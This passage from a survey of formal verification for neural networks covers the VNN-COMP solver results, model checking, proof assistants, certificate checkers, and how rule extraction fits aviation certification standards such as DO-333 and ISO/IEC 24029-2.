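Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the solvers on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the solver α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it settled 2,575 of 2,699, or 95%, in 2025. The main track grew from 16 sets of tasks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, so the slightly lower share doesn't indicate that the solver got worse.

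The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 tasks is to prove that the network's answer stays the same when part of an image varies, from a single pixel to all of them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 in 2026, yet it settled only 123 of 200 tasks on two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team that proposed the transformer tasks had removed those that a simpler method could prove. Still, the number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The number of undecided neurons matters more, so one set of tasks uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more of these neurons.

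Even 3SAT, the hard problem that Wurm translated into rule checking, is often manageable at moderate size. One set of tasks turns 100 random 3SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into ReLU networks, and four solvers answered all 100 correctly.

The table compares six of the strongest solvers. Not every solver attempted every set of tasks, so a low total may reflect missing features.

| Solver | 2025: settled | 2025: wrong, exact check | 2025: wrong, with tolerance | 2026: settled | 2026: wrong |
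|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1,776 | 1 |

The wrong answers include false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof makes a solver unsound. Agate, a newcomer that placed thirteenth, gave 955 wrong answers in 2026, and its developer reported that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. An engineer can catch that kind of error by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but there is no such simple test for a proof.

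The two columns for 2025 differ because of rounding. Solvers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties in a set designed to expose unsound solvers, yet under the exact check CORA received credit for proving 18 of them. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, CORA's wrong answers rose by 18.

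For 2026 the organisers decided that a counterexample counts against a proof only if it violates the property exactly, with no tolerance, on a reference installation. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points, but it doesn't invalidate a proof that the property holds. This rule is reasonable for scoring, but in safety work a property that holds only by such a small margin should probably be treated as unproved.

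A wrong proof can also go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. The solver ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than α,β-CROWN. But the proposers had removed tasks for which they could find a counterexample, so a counterexample was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, which is a reason to treat its 200 proofs with caution.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave no wrong answers in the main track. Users of any solver must still trust its code, and Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for solvers to supply proofs for their positive verdicts.

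### From one decision to a whole run

In 2005, researchers at the University of Kent used the model checker UPPAAL to examine a neural network while it was learning XOR, a function that is "on" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The researchers modelled each neuron as a small automaton that collects its inputs, computes for five time units, passes on the result and adjusts its weights.

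The researchers wanted to know whether the network would settle into giving only correct answers within 5,000 time units. UPPAAL could not express this property directly, so they added another automaton, which waits for the deadline and moves to a state called "Fail" if the network gives a wrong answer afterwards. UPPAAL proved that "Fail" was unreachable.

The researchers had in mind controllers that must adapt quickly after a failure, as the learning network on NASA's F-15 was meant to do. Such a guarantee would have been valuable there, but XOR has only four possible inputs. The weights also started at random values around 0.2. If the model fixed the starting weights and the order of examples, the checker followed essentially one training run, and different starting weights would need another proof.

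If the weights no longer change, a model checker doesn't need to represent the neurons at all. It only needs to know which action the network chooses in each state. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains how the tool COOL-MC uses this:

1. An engineer describes the environment: its states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next.
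2. COOL-MC begins at the initial state, runs the network on it and records the chosen action.
3. It adds every state that this action could lead to, runs the network on each of those, and continues until it finds no new states.
4. The model checker Storm calculates the probability that the resulting model has the required property.

Suppose a robot is next to its goal, and the network's action takes it there with probability 0.8, leaves it in place with probability 0.1, and drops it into a hole with probability 0.1. The probability *p* of eventually reaching the goal satisfies p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p is about 0.889. The model checker Storm solves larger systems of such equations with a small numerical error, whereas a simulation would estimate *p* from a sample of runs.

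Farooq and Iqbal's drone model had to approximate the networks with trees, so its results depended on the trees' fidelity to the networks. COOL-MC avoids that problem because it takes every action from the network itself, but its results still depend on an accurate description of the environment.

### Networks that a language model wrote

Gross used COOL-MC to check networks whose weights had been chosen in an unusual way. A large language model received a description of the task and wrote down every weight as a number, without any training of the network. This is possible because ReLU neurons can implement rules. For a whole-number input *f* and a limit *c*,

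ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

is 1 if *f* is at least *c*, and 0 otherwise. Two such pairs and one further neuron can represent "if the first input is at least 3 and the second at least 2, choose action *a*". The language model also wrote notes on what the neurons were supposed to compute. This is rule extraction in reverse: the rules come first, and the check establishes whether the network built from them behaves as required.

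Gross tested two language models on three tasks, with three runs per combination. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success at the first attempt. In one task, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid must complete two jobs and refuel on the way. Two of the networks for this task chose a best action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

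The opposite also happened in a further experiment, where the taxi had to complete both jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes, which raised the figure to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to zero. Accuracy in single decisions, like fidelity, doesn't measure how much harm the wrong decisions cause. After feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network in one round.

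Gross also checked the six two-job networks on a version with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The earlier proofs were correct, but the property they checked ended with the second job, so they didn't cover what happened afterwards.

### Too many states

The models in these experiments are small. A slippery 4 by 4 grid needed 17 states. Going from two jobs to three in the taxi task nearly doubled the number of states, from 8,560 to 16,496.

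The number of states grows much faster when a system gains independent parts. A taxi with 25 possible positions, 11 fuel levels and a seat that is either free or occupied has 25 × 11 × 2 = 550 possible states. Two such taxis have 550², or 302,500, and three have about 166 million. COOL-MC adds only the states that the network's own actions can reach, which may be far fewer, but there can still be too many to fit in a computer's memory.

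Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. If engineers record speed and gap in steps of 0.01, the braking car has 101², or 10,201, states. Adding two more variables at the same resolution gives about 104 million states, and the proof would cover only the rounded values. The solvers in the competition can handle continuous inputs without this problem, but they normally check a single run.

Some properties over time can be proved by checking a single step. Engineers look for a region that contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves in one step. A system that starts inside the region then stays there, as in the Rodin Handbook's traffic-light proof. A solver can check both conditions if the network and the equations of motion are combined into one large network. The competition includes 12 such tasks, from control problems with two to six variables, and the best solvers proved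 six and refuted the other six. Checking one step avoids listing the states, but someone has to find a suitable region first. In these tasks, another neural network defines the region.

### Who supplies the property?

All these methods require someone to state the property before the check begins. Manganaris and colleagues call formal specifications the starting point for applying formal methods to robots, and note that behaving "as desired" is an ambiguous requirement. Engineers can make that requirement precise for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with if-then properties for a network that predicts the remaining life of a component. Each property gives the expected range of the output for certain ranges of the inputs. These properties have the same form as the box rules for the F-15, but engineers wrote them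 as requirements instead of extracting them from the network.

A camera network takes pixels as input, and no formula over pixel values defines "contains a pedestrian". If engineers had such a formula, they could use it as the detector instead of the network. They could use a second network as the definition, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both could miss the same pedestrian.

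Researchers therefore prove substitute properties that they can write down. One set of tasks uses a small version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property is that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence when the pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases in 2026. The property refers to a starting image instead of a definition of the object, so each proof covers only images close to that one. A detector could pass every such test and still miss people in dark coats if none appeared in the starting images.

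Another set concerns movements of a camera indoors, which are closer to real conditions than arbitrary changes to pixels. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof about them gives little assurance about a camera on a moving car.

A third approach adds a network that generates an image of a vehicle from a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property to prove is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined network has only five inputs, and engineers can restrict each one to a range. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 properties of this kind and refuted 12. These proofs cover far more varied images than proofs about small pixel changes do, but only images that the generator can produce. If the generator draws a vehicle at the wrong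 distance, the property can fail even when the estimate is correct.

Rule extraction differs by proposing properties that nobody had to think of beforehand, which a solver can then check. The best examples are the rules that ACAS Xu experts confirmed as valid and new to them, which a list of ten properties written in advance would not have included.

However, an extracted rule describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. A solver would immediately prove that the braking network follows the rule "If the speed is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4, the car does not brake", but this behavior is a fault. Someone who knows about braking has to read the rule to recognize the fault.

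Even that is difficult for a pedestrian detector. An extraction method might produce the rule "if neuron 12 is on and neuron 40 is off, the network outputs 'no pedestrian'", and a solver might prove that it holds for every possible image. Engineers would still have to go back to testing to find out whether the rule is dangerous, by collecting images that satisfy it and looking for people in them.

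## What does theorem proving add, and what does it cost?

A solver's proof result is only as reliable as its code, and several of the strongest solvers gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition. With theorem proving, engineers have to trust less code. They can also combine a fact about a network with facts about the car or robot it controls, and cover runs of any length. Theorem proving takes more human effort, more computing time, or both.

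### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are widely used examples. The first step in the earlier proof that the braking network always brakes when *s* is at least 0.8 and *g* at most 0.4 was that 2s − g − 0.5 is at least 0.7. A proof assistant accepts this step only if it follows from theorems it already has, such as "if a ≥ b and c ≤ d, then a − c ≥ b − d".

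Users rarely write out such steps and instead call tactics, which are programs that search for them. Tactics can be large and contain bugs, but a small program called the kernel checks everything they produce. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty.

The kernel checks only that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms the user has entered. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) presents five theoretical results about a machine-learning method, all checked in Lean with no steps missing. Lean's mathematical library lacked some standard results the proofs needed, or lacked them in a convenient form, so the researchers entered them as axioms. The kernel would not detect an error in copying one of these results.

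### Networks inside the proof assistant

The most direct way to use a proof assistant is to define the network in it and prove properties there. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) does this for a network that classifies digits. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) describes their current Isabelle library, which includes a smaller example. Its network has four inputs, 16 hidden neurons and three outputs, and classifies a picture of 2 by 2 pixels as a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Each pixel has a value from 0 (white) to 1 (black).

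Isabelle proved that this network is equal to a short formula with if-then conditions. After halving the numbers in it, the formula first computes

n = x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀

from the four pixels. The network reports a line in one direction if *n* is within about 0.5 of 3 or 12, a line in the other direction if *n* is within about 0.5 of 5 or 10, and otherwise no line. In effect, it reads the pixels as the digits of a binary number. Each of the 16 black-and-white pictures has its own number from 0 to 15, and the four pictures with a line have the numbers 3, 5, 10 and 12.

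This is an extracted rule set with a machine-checked proof that it matches the network, and it exposes a fault in the network. The network classifies all 16 black-and-white pictures correctly. But when x₀ is 0.375 and the other pixels are white, *n* is 3, and the network reports a line in a picture with a single grey pixel.

Brucker and Stell also proved that small changes in the pixels do not change the answer for pictures with a line. For the picture with number 3, the black pixels may fall to 0.96 and the white ones may rise to 0.04. This margin is nearly the largest possible because, by the formula, *n* can reach 3 + 12*m* if the white pixels rise by *m*, and this exceeds 3.5 once *m* is above about 0.042.

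Each of these proofs takes a single command. Most of the work went into the library, whose documentation runs to more than 200 pages of definitions and supporting theorems. Applying the proofs to the original network also depends on testing. Isabelle calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the original network, trained with Google's TensorFlow software, uses rounded 32-bit numbers. Brucker and Stell therefore compared the two versions' outputs on test data and accepted tiny differences.

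Similar work exists for Rocq. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (2023) translates a ReLU-type network into a single function made of linear pieces, with a machine-checked proof that the translation is correct. But network size severely limits this approach. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant at a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights. By contrast, solvers have proved properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

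*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Engineers usually train a network in one program, then export it to a file for the solver. If the export changes how the network pads an image, for example, the solver may correctly prove a property of a network that nobody uses. TorchLean uses a single definition in Lean to train, run and analyse the network. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors, whose correctness is a stated assumption.

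TorchLean is weaker than a specialised solver. On 30 properties of digit-recognition networks, its Lean program proved six, while an external program found bounds strong enough for 13. George and colleagues count external results as proved only after Lean checks them. Even the six depend on more than Lean's kernel, because the program used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel cannot check.

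Lean can also reproduce 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, which removes that assumption but is much slower. A small search for counterexamples to a controller's stability took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and about 1,212 seconds in Lean's bit-by-bit mode, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Certificates that a simpler program can check

Verifying a large network requires a solver, and mature solvers are so complicated that *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls verifying one directly close to infeasible. Instead, the solver can output a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

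The braking property "if the gap exceeds the speed by at least 0.2, the car does not brake" illustrates how this works. When h₁ is on, a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

3s − 2g − 0.7 > 0 (the car brakes)

g − s − 0.2 ≥ 0 (the gap exceeds the speed by at least 0.2)

1 − g ≥ 0 (the gap is at most 1)

Multiplying the three conditions by 1, 3 and 1 and adding the results cancels *s* and *g* and leaves −0.3 > 0, which is impossible. The three multipliers are the certificate for this case. When h₁ is off, the first condition becomes s − g − 0.2 > 0, and adding the second gives −0.4 > 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

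A certificate from the solver Marabou is a tree of such cases. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe how a checker works through it:

1. At each branching point, check that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a neuron in the network, so that no case is missing.
2. Check each tighter limit that Marabou derived for a neuron along the way, using multipliers supplied for that purpose.
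3. At the end of each branch, combine the constraints with the given multipliers and check that they contradict each other.
4. Accept the certificate only if every branch passes.

Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and rounds its numbers, so its results could be wrong. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another checker, Imarabou, in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run programs and uses exact arithmetic. They proved that Imarabou's use of Farkas' lemma is sound, that the two cases of a neuron cover every possibility, and that each kind of tighter limit is valid. They did not combine these results into a proof that the whole checker is sound, leaving that for later work.

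The original checker and Imarabou both accepted all 90 certificates from a robot-navigation test. The original took about 0.05 seconds on average, while Imarabou took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their choice of data structures that are easy to reason about.

Some of this overhead seems avoidable. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking a set of multipliers exactly takes time proportional to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them. But a certificate may contain a huge number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that remove facts the solver learned but the proof doesn't need. The best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%,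 while the solver took 7% to 20% longer.

A surrogate can also shorten certificates. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the solver proves the property for a smaller network. A second part of the certificate proves that the smaller network over-approximates the original, so the property also holds for the original. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees had a measured fidelity but no such proof.

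### A contract between the network and the car

In the third approach, engineers use a proof assistant to show that a system is safe if its network satisfies a precisely stated contract, and a solver to check that the network satisfies it. Daggitt and colleagues designed the Vehicle language for this and tested it on a simulated car that has to stay on a straight road six metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. At each step, the network receives the current and previous sensor readings and changes the car's sideways velocity.

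The contract follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the car's distance from the centre line, *q* its distance one step earlier, *c* the network's correction and *d* the change in the wind. The car's next movement equals its last one, p − q, plus *c* and *d*, so

next position = 2p − q + c + d

A correction of q − 2p would cancel everything except the wind. The network receives only the readings *x* and *y*, so the contract requires *c* to be less than 1.25 away from y − 2x whenever both readings are at most 3.25 metres from the centre. Sensor errors can add 2 × 0.25 for the current reading and 0.25 for the previous one, and the wind can add 1. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next reading is then less than 3.25 metres from the centre, so the contract applies again, and the argument repeats for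 as long as the car drives. Daggitt and colleagues proved the result for runs of any length in Agda, another proof assistant.

This proof does not refer to the network's weights. Vehicle translates the contract into two queries for Marabou, which looks for inputs where the correction is too high or too low. The translation includes details that are easy to get wrong by hand. For example, the network was trained on positions scaled to the range 0 to 1, so the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625.

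The Agda proof treats the network as an unknown function and relies on Vehicle's result that it satisfies the contract. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the result, so if someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translation for Marabou is correct, but did not prove this for the export to Agda. They hope to replace the stored results with certificates that a proof assistant can check directly.

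The Vehicle paper describes its car as a toy example. The method is hard to apply to camera images or language because it needs a contract that someone can write down. But where a contract exists, network size is a problem only for the solver, and engineers can replace the network without redoing the proof about the car.

### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, directly tested whether knowing how a network works makes it easier to prove something about it. (Jason Gross, the lead author, is not the Gross who ran the COOL-MC experiments.) Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and one head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63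 and output the largest. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

A transformer of this kind gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number that receives the most. Gross and colleagues used this mechanism to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. A general theorem shows that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy, and a program runs the calculation on one network's weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

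| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for a shared variable | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention pattern | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The first proof needs no understanding of how the network works, but it involves running the network on about 16.8 million inputs. For the second, Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right about mixtures of those sequences, which have the same length but can contain more different numbers. Because the order of the numbers hardly affects the network's output, they could also assume the worst order without weakening the guarantee much. The second proof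 is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

The third and fourth proofs take about the same amount of work, but one guarantees twice as much as the other. The weaker proof minimizes two terms separately even though they share a variable. Interval arithmetic was too cautious about h₁ and h₂ for the same reason. The stronger proof avoids much of this problem by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before minimizing. Knowing which parts of the network barely vary shows where this will help.

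A proof must allow for the worst possible value of anything the explanation leaves out. In the part of the network that directs attention, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But this part is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

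Interpretation therefore helped with proof here, though only for tiny networks and a task with an exact definition of the right answer. The guarantees also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified attention pattern more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later applications, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and describes the method as a way to judge an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how much that proof guarantees. This is a stricter test than fidelity, because a proof must also bound the network's behaviour on inputs where it differs from the explanation. Prophecy's layer patterns would do well on this test, since they shortened a proof about ACAS Xu.

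### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI systems now write substantial machine-checked proofs, which reduces the weeks or months that specialists used to spend filling in steps. The kernel checks an AI-written proof like any other, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Without a kernel, people still have to check the work. Hara and Watanabe, for example, used ChatGPT and Claude to help with experimental code and theoretical analysis, then reviewed the results themselves. Certificates would help with AI-written solvers such as Vibecheck, because a checked certificate is valid however the solver was written.

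Machine learning can also help find a proof. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) trains a network to represent a function whose existence would prove a system safe or stable. For stability, this function could be a kind of energy that falls at every step. A solver then checks the function against a full model of the system, and if the check fails, the network is trained further.

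For neural networks, however, writing the proof steps was often a small part of the work. Brucker and Stell's proofs about noise took one command each, and Imandra proved the rules for tighter limits automatically. An AI can reduce the 106 seconds of computing time per certificate only by finding a shorter proof or writing a faster checker. Checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so some true rules have no short proof in any system unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

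Someone also still has to choose the property and the model. The model in the car example assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step. If it can change by 1.1, the limit on the car's position rises to 3.1 metres, and the proof no longer guarantees that the car stays on the road. An AI could suggest a better figure, but the kernel cannot check whether that figure is realistic for a real road. Someone also has to read the final theorem and confirm that it expresses the requirement. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged only 45% of formal specifications correctly, so this check may become the least reliable step once proofs are easy to produce.

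### What has to be trusted

Theorem proving and rule extraction can lead to the same conclusion, such as "the car always brakes when it is fast and close", but the conclusion depends on different things in each case.

| How engineers reach the conclusion | What they have to trust |
|---|---|
| Check only the extracted rules | The program that checks the rules, and that the network never differs from them in a way that matters |
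| Confirm an extracted rule with a solver | The solver, including its handling of rounding |
| Check the solver's certificate with Imarabou | Imandra, and the parts of the checker not yet covered by a complete proof |
| Prove the property in Isabelle | Isabelle's kernel, and any axioms the user has added |
| Prove the system safe with Vehicle and Agda | Agda, Vehicle, Marabou and the model of the car and the wind |

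In every row, engineers also have to trust that the property is the right one and that the network they analysed behaves like the one in the car, including its rounding. The conclusion depends on how well the rules match the network only in the first row. In the second row, the extraction program, like a tactic, doesn't have to be reliable, because the solver rejects any false rule.

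## Does rule extraction count as a formal method under current standards?

Rule extraction meets the broad definition of a formal method that Taylor and Darrah used, because it requires only techniques from formal logic and doesn't limit how far the rules may differ from the network. Both the box rules for iris flowers and the later exact rules qualify. Engineers who want an aviation authority to accept a proof in place of some tests have to meet a stricter definition.

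### What DO-333 requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and DO-333 (2011) is its supplement on formal methods. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while their group was still drafting it. They define a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model's notation must have an unambiguous, mathematically defined form and meaning. The analysis must be sound, which means it "never asserts a property to be true when it may not be true".

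*Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis-tool vendor AbsInt, quotes the soundness condition from the published supplement. It also quotes a general definition of formal methods as "mathematically based techniques" for specifying, developing and verifying software, which is almost as broad as Taylor and Darrah's. The strict condition therefore matters mainly when engineers want to use an analysis as verification evidence.

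DO-333 recognises three kinds of formal analysis: theorem proving (and similar deductive methods), model checking and abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation computes sets of values guaranteed to include every value a program can produce. Interval arithmetic is a simple example. NASA's *DO-333 case studies* illustrates all three kinds of analysis on the same flight guidance system.

Soundness is a property of the method, so one correct verdict does not establish it. An engineer who checks only the one-question braking tree would correctly approve the requirement to brake when the speed is at least 0.8 and the gap is at most 0.4. That approval is correct only by luck, because the same method also approves a property that the network violates.

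*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the draft, adds that a formal model must be a conservative representation of whatever it stands for. Anything engineers prove about the model must then also hold for the real thing. Rules can meet this condition if they leave the uncertain cases open. For the braking network, one such description is:

- If the speed is at least 0.8 and the gap at most 0.4, the car brakes.
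- If the speed is at most 0.3, the car does not brake.
- For all other inputs, either outcome is possible.

The first two rules are true of the network, and the last cannot be wrong. A model checker could safely use this description, but it leaves 62% of evenly spread inputs undecided. A similar default rule could have covered the gaps between the F-15 boxes if someone had first proved the box rules.

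### Fitted, proved and deployed rules

The table applies both definitions to three ways of using extracted rules.

| Use of the rules | Taylor and Darrah's definition | DO-333's conditions for formal analysis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data and analysed as a description of the network | Meets it | Does not meet them | A property of the rules may be false of the network |
| Proved of the network | Meets it | Can meet them | The network is the formal model, and a sound solver analyses it |
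| Deployed in place of the network | Meets it | Can meet them | The rules are the product, so an analysis of them concerns the right system |

Fitted rules are not a conservative representation of a network, even when their fidelity is high. This is true of both a tree that matches the network on 99.9% of inputs and an automaton with a statistical guarantee.

For proved rules, the proof is the part that qualifies as a formal analysis. Thrun's method includes a proof, while Prophecy relies on a solver to provide one. Brown and colleagues describe two further conditions that affect such rules. If engineers analyse source code, they must show that the properties also hold for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. By the same reasoning, a rule proved with exact arithmetic needs evidence that it still holds with the rounding in the aircraft's computer.

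The other condition concerns requirements that engineers add during design, which people have to review because formal methods cannot show that such requirements are correct or have a reason to exist. An extracted rule that matches no written requirement also needs human review, like the review experts gave the ACAS Xu rules.

If the rules replace the network, as VIPER's trees do, engineers can treat them much like ordinary software. Test coverage also becomes informative again. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can exercise every neuron in a network and reach 100% coverage. A test of a decision tree follows a single path, so engineers can easily find branches that no test has reached. According to Brown and colleagues, testing the final program remains mandatory even with a complete proof. If engineers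 review and test the tree without any formal analysis, they don't need to comply with DO-333.

### Is writing the rules down enough?

Taylor and Darrah could reply that formal methods include specification as well as proof. Brown and colleagues accept that when people write requirements or a design in a formal notation, they can find errors early, because they have to look more closely to use it. The notation helps even if nobody goes on to prove anything. Extracted rules could also be the nearest substitute for a readable implementation, which a trained neural network lacks. According to Logical Hacking, a site that presents Brucker's research, standards such as EN 50128, for railway software, usually rely on an implementation that engineers can read and compare with a specification.

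This is a good argument for using fitted rules to look for errors, as the F-15 reviewers did, as long as engineers confirm any suspected fault on the network itself.

Extracted rules are only partly comparable to a formal specification, however. People write a specification to state what a system should do, and they find errors because they have to settle points that were vague. An extraction program writes its rules from what the network did on certain inputs, without requiring anyone to settle such points. The rules get closer scrutiny only when someone reads them, and the experiments with readers give little reason to expect that they would notice most faults. A specification also has authority over the program, so engineers normally correct the program if the two disagree. A disagreement between fitted rules and a network shows that the rules are wrong about the network, but not which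 of them is right about the aircraft.

Brown and colleagues also distinguish reviews, which assess correctness qualitatively, from analyses, which assess it repeatably. Fitted rules are most useful as an aid to review. On that reading, Taylor and Darrah were right that rule extraction can contribute to verification and validation, and that it is a formal method under the definition they chose. But engineers still could not replace tests with an analysis of fitted rules on the basis of that definition.

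### The international standard for neural networks

DO-333 is a supplement for conventional software. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) deals directly with formal methods for neural networks. It describes them as mathematical techniques for rigorously specifying and verifying systems to prove them correct. The standard's three steps resemble Huth and Ryan's division of formal verification, but the first requires a model that precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system. The last step produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

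The standard lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as formal methods, but not rule extraction. The contents page, introduction and definitions do not mention rule extraction either. The standard's glossary defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", which is not the usual meaning.

This omission is weak evidence against rule extraction, because the standard covers only robustness, whereas extracted rules can describe any behaviour. Some proved rules still fit the standard's categories. A FAME explanation guarantees that a network's answer stays the same while certain pixels vary slightly, which the standard calls a stability property. Thrun's interval calculations closely resemble abstract interpretation. But a tree fitted to a sample of a network's answers would fail at the first step, because it does not capture all possible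 behaviours.

### Which aviation documents are in force

The aviation documents on machine learning are mostly drafts or non-binding guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper in March 2024. Applicants can use its objectives to prepare for approval, but EASA states that they are not yet definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for comment (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit logic or rules) and advanced automation.

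EASA is also preparing rules in response to the European Union's AI Act. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

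ED-324, also called ARP6983, is a joint standard from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's annual report from that month (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 roadmap is a strategy document, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that it does not yet prescribe detailed certification rules.

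### Explainability, proof and learning in flight

Extracted rules fit best under the explainability objectives in EASA's Issue 02. Issue 02 acknowledges that even a careful development process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. The first objective is therefore to identify who needs explanations and what expertise they have. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

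In their summary of EASA's expectations, Bezzecchi and colleagues name rule extraction as one possible explainability technique for neural networks, alongside heatmaps for vision systems. The example is theirs, not EASA's, and it concerns understanding a network rather than proving its properties. They report that the FAA wants AI decisions to be traceable to requirements and open to human understanding or oversight. The committee behind ED-324 listed explainability among the problems its standard would need to address.

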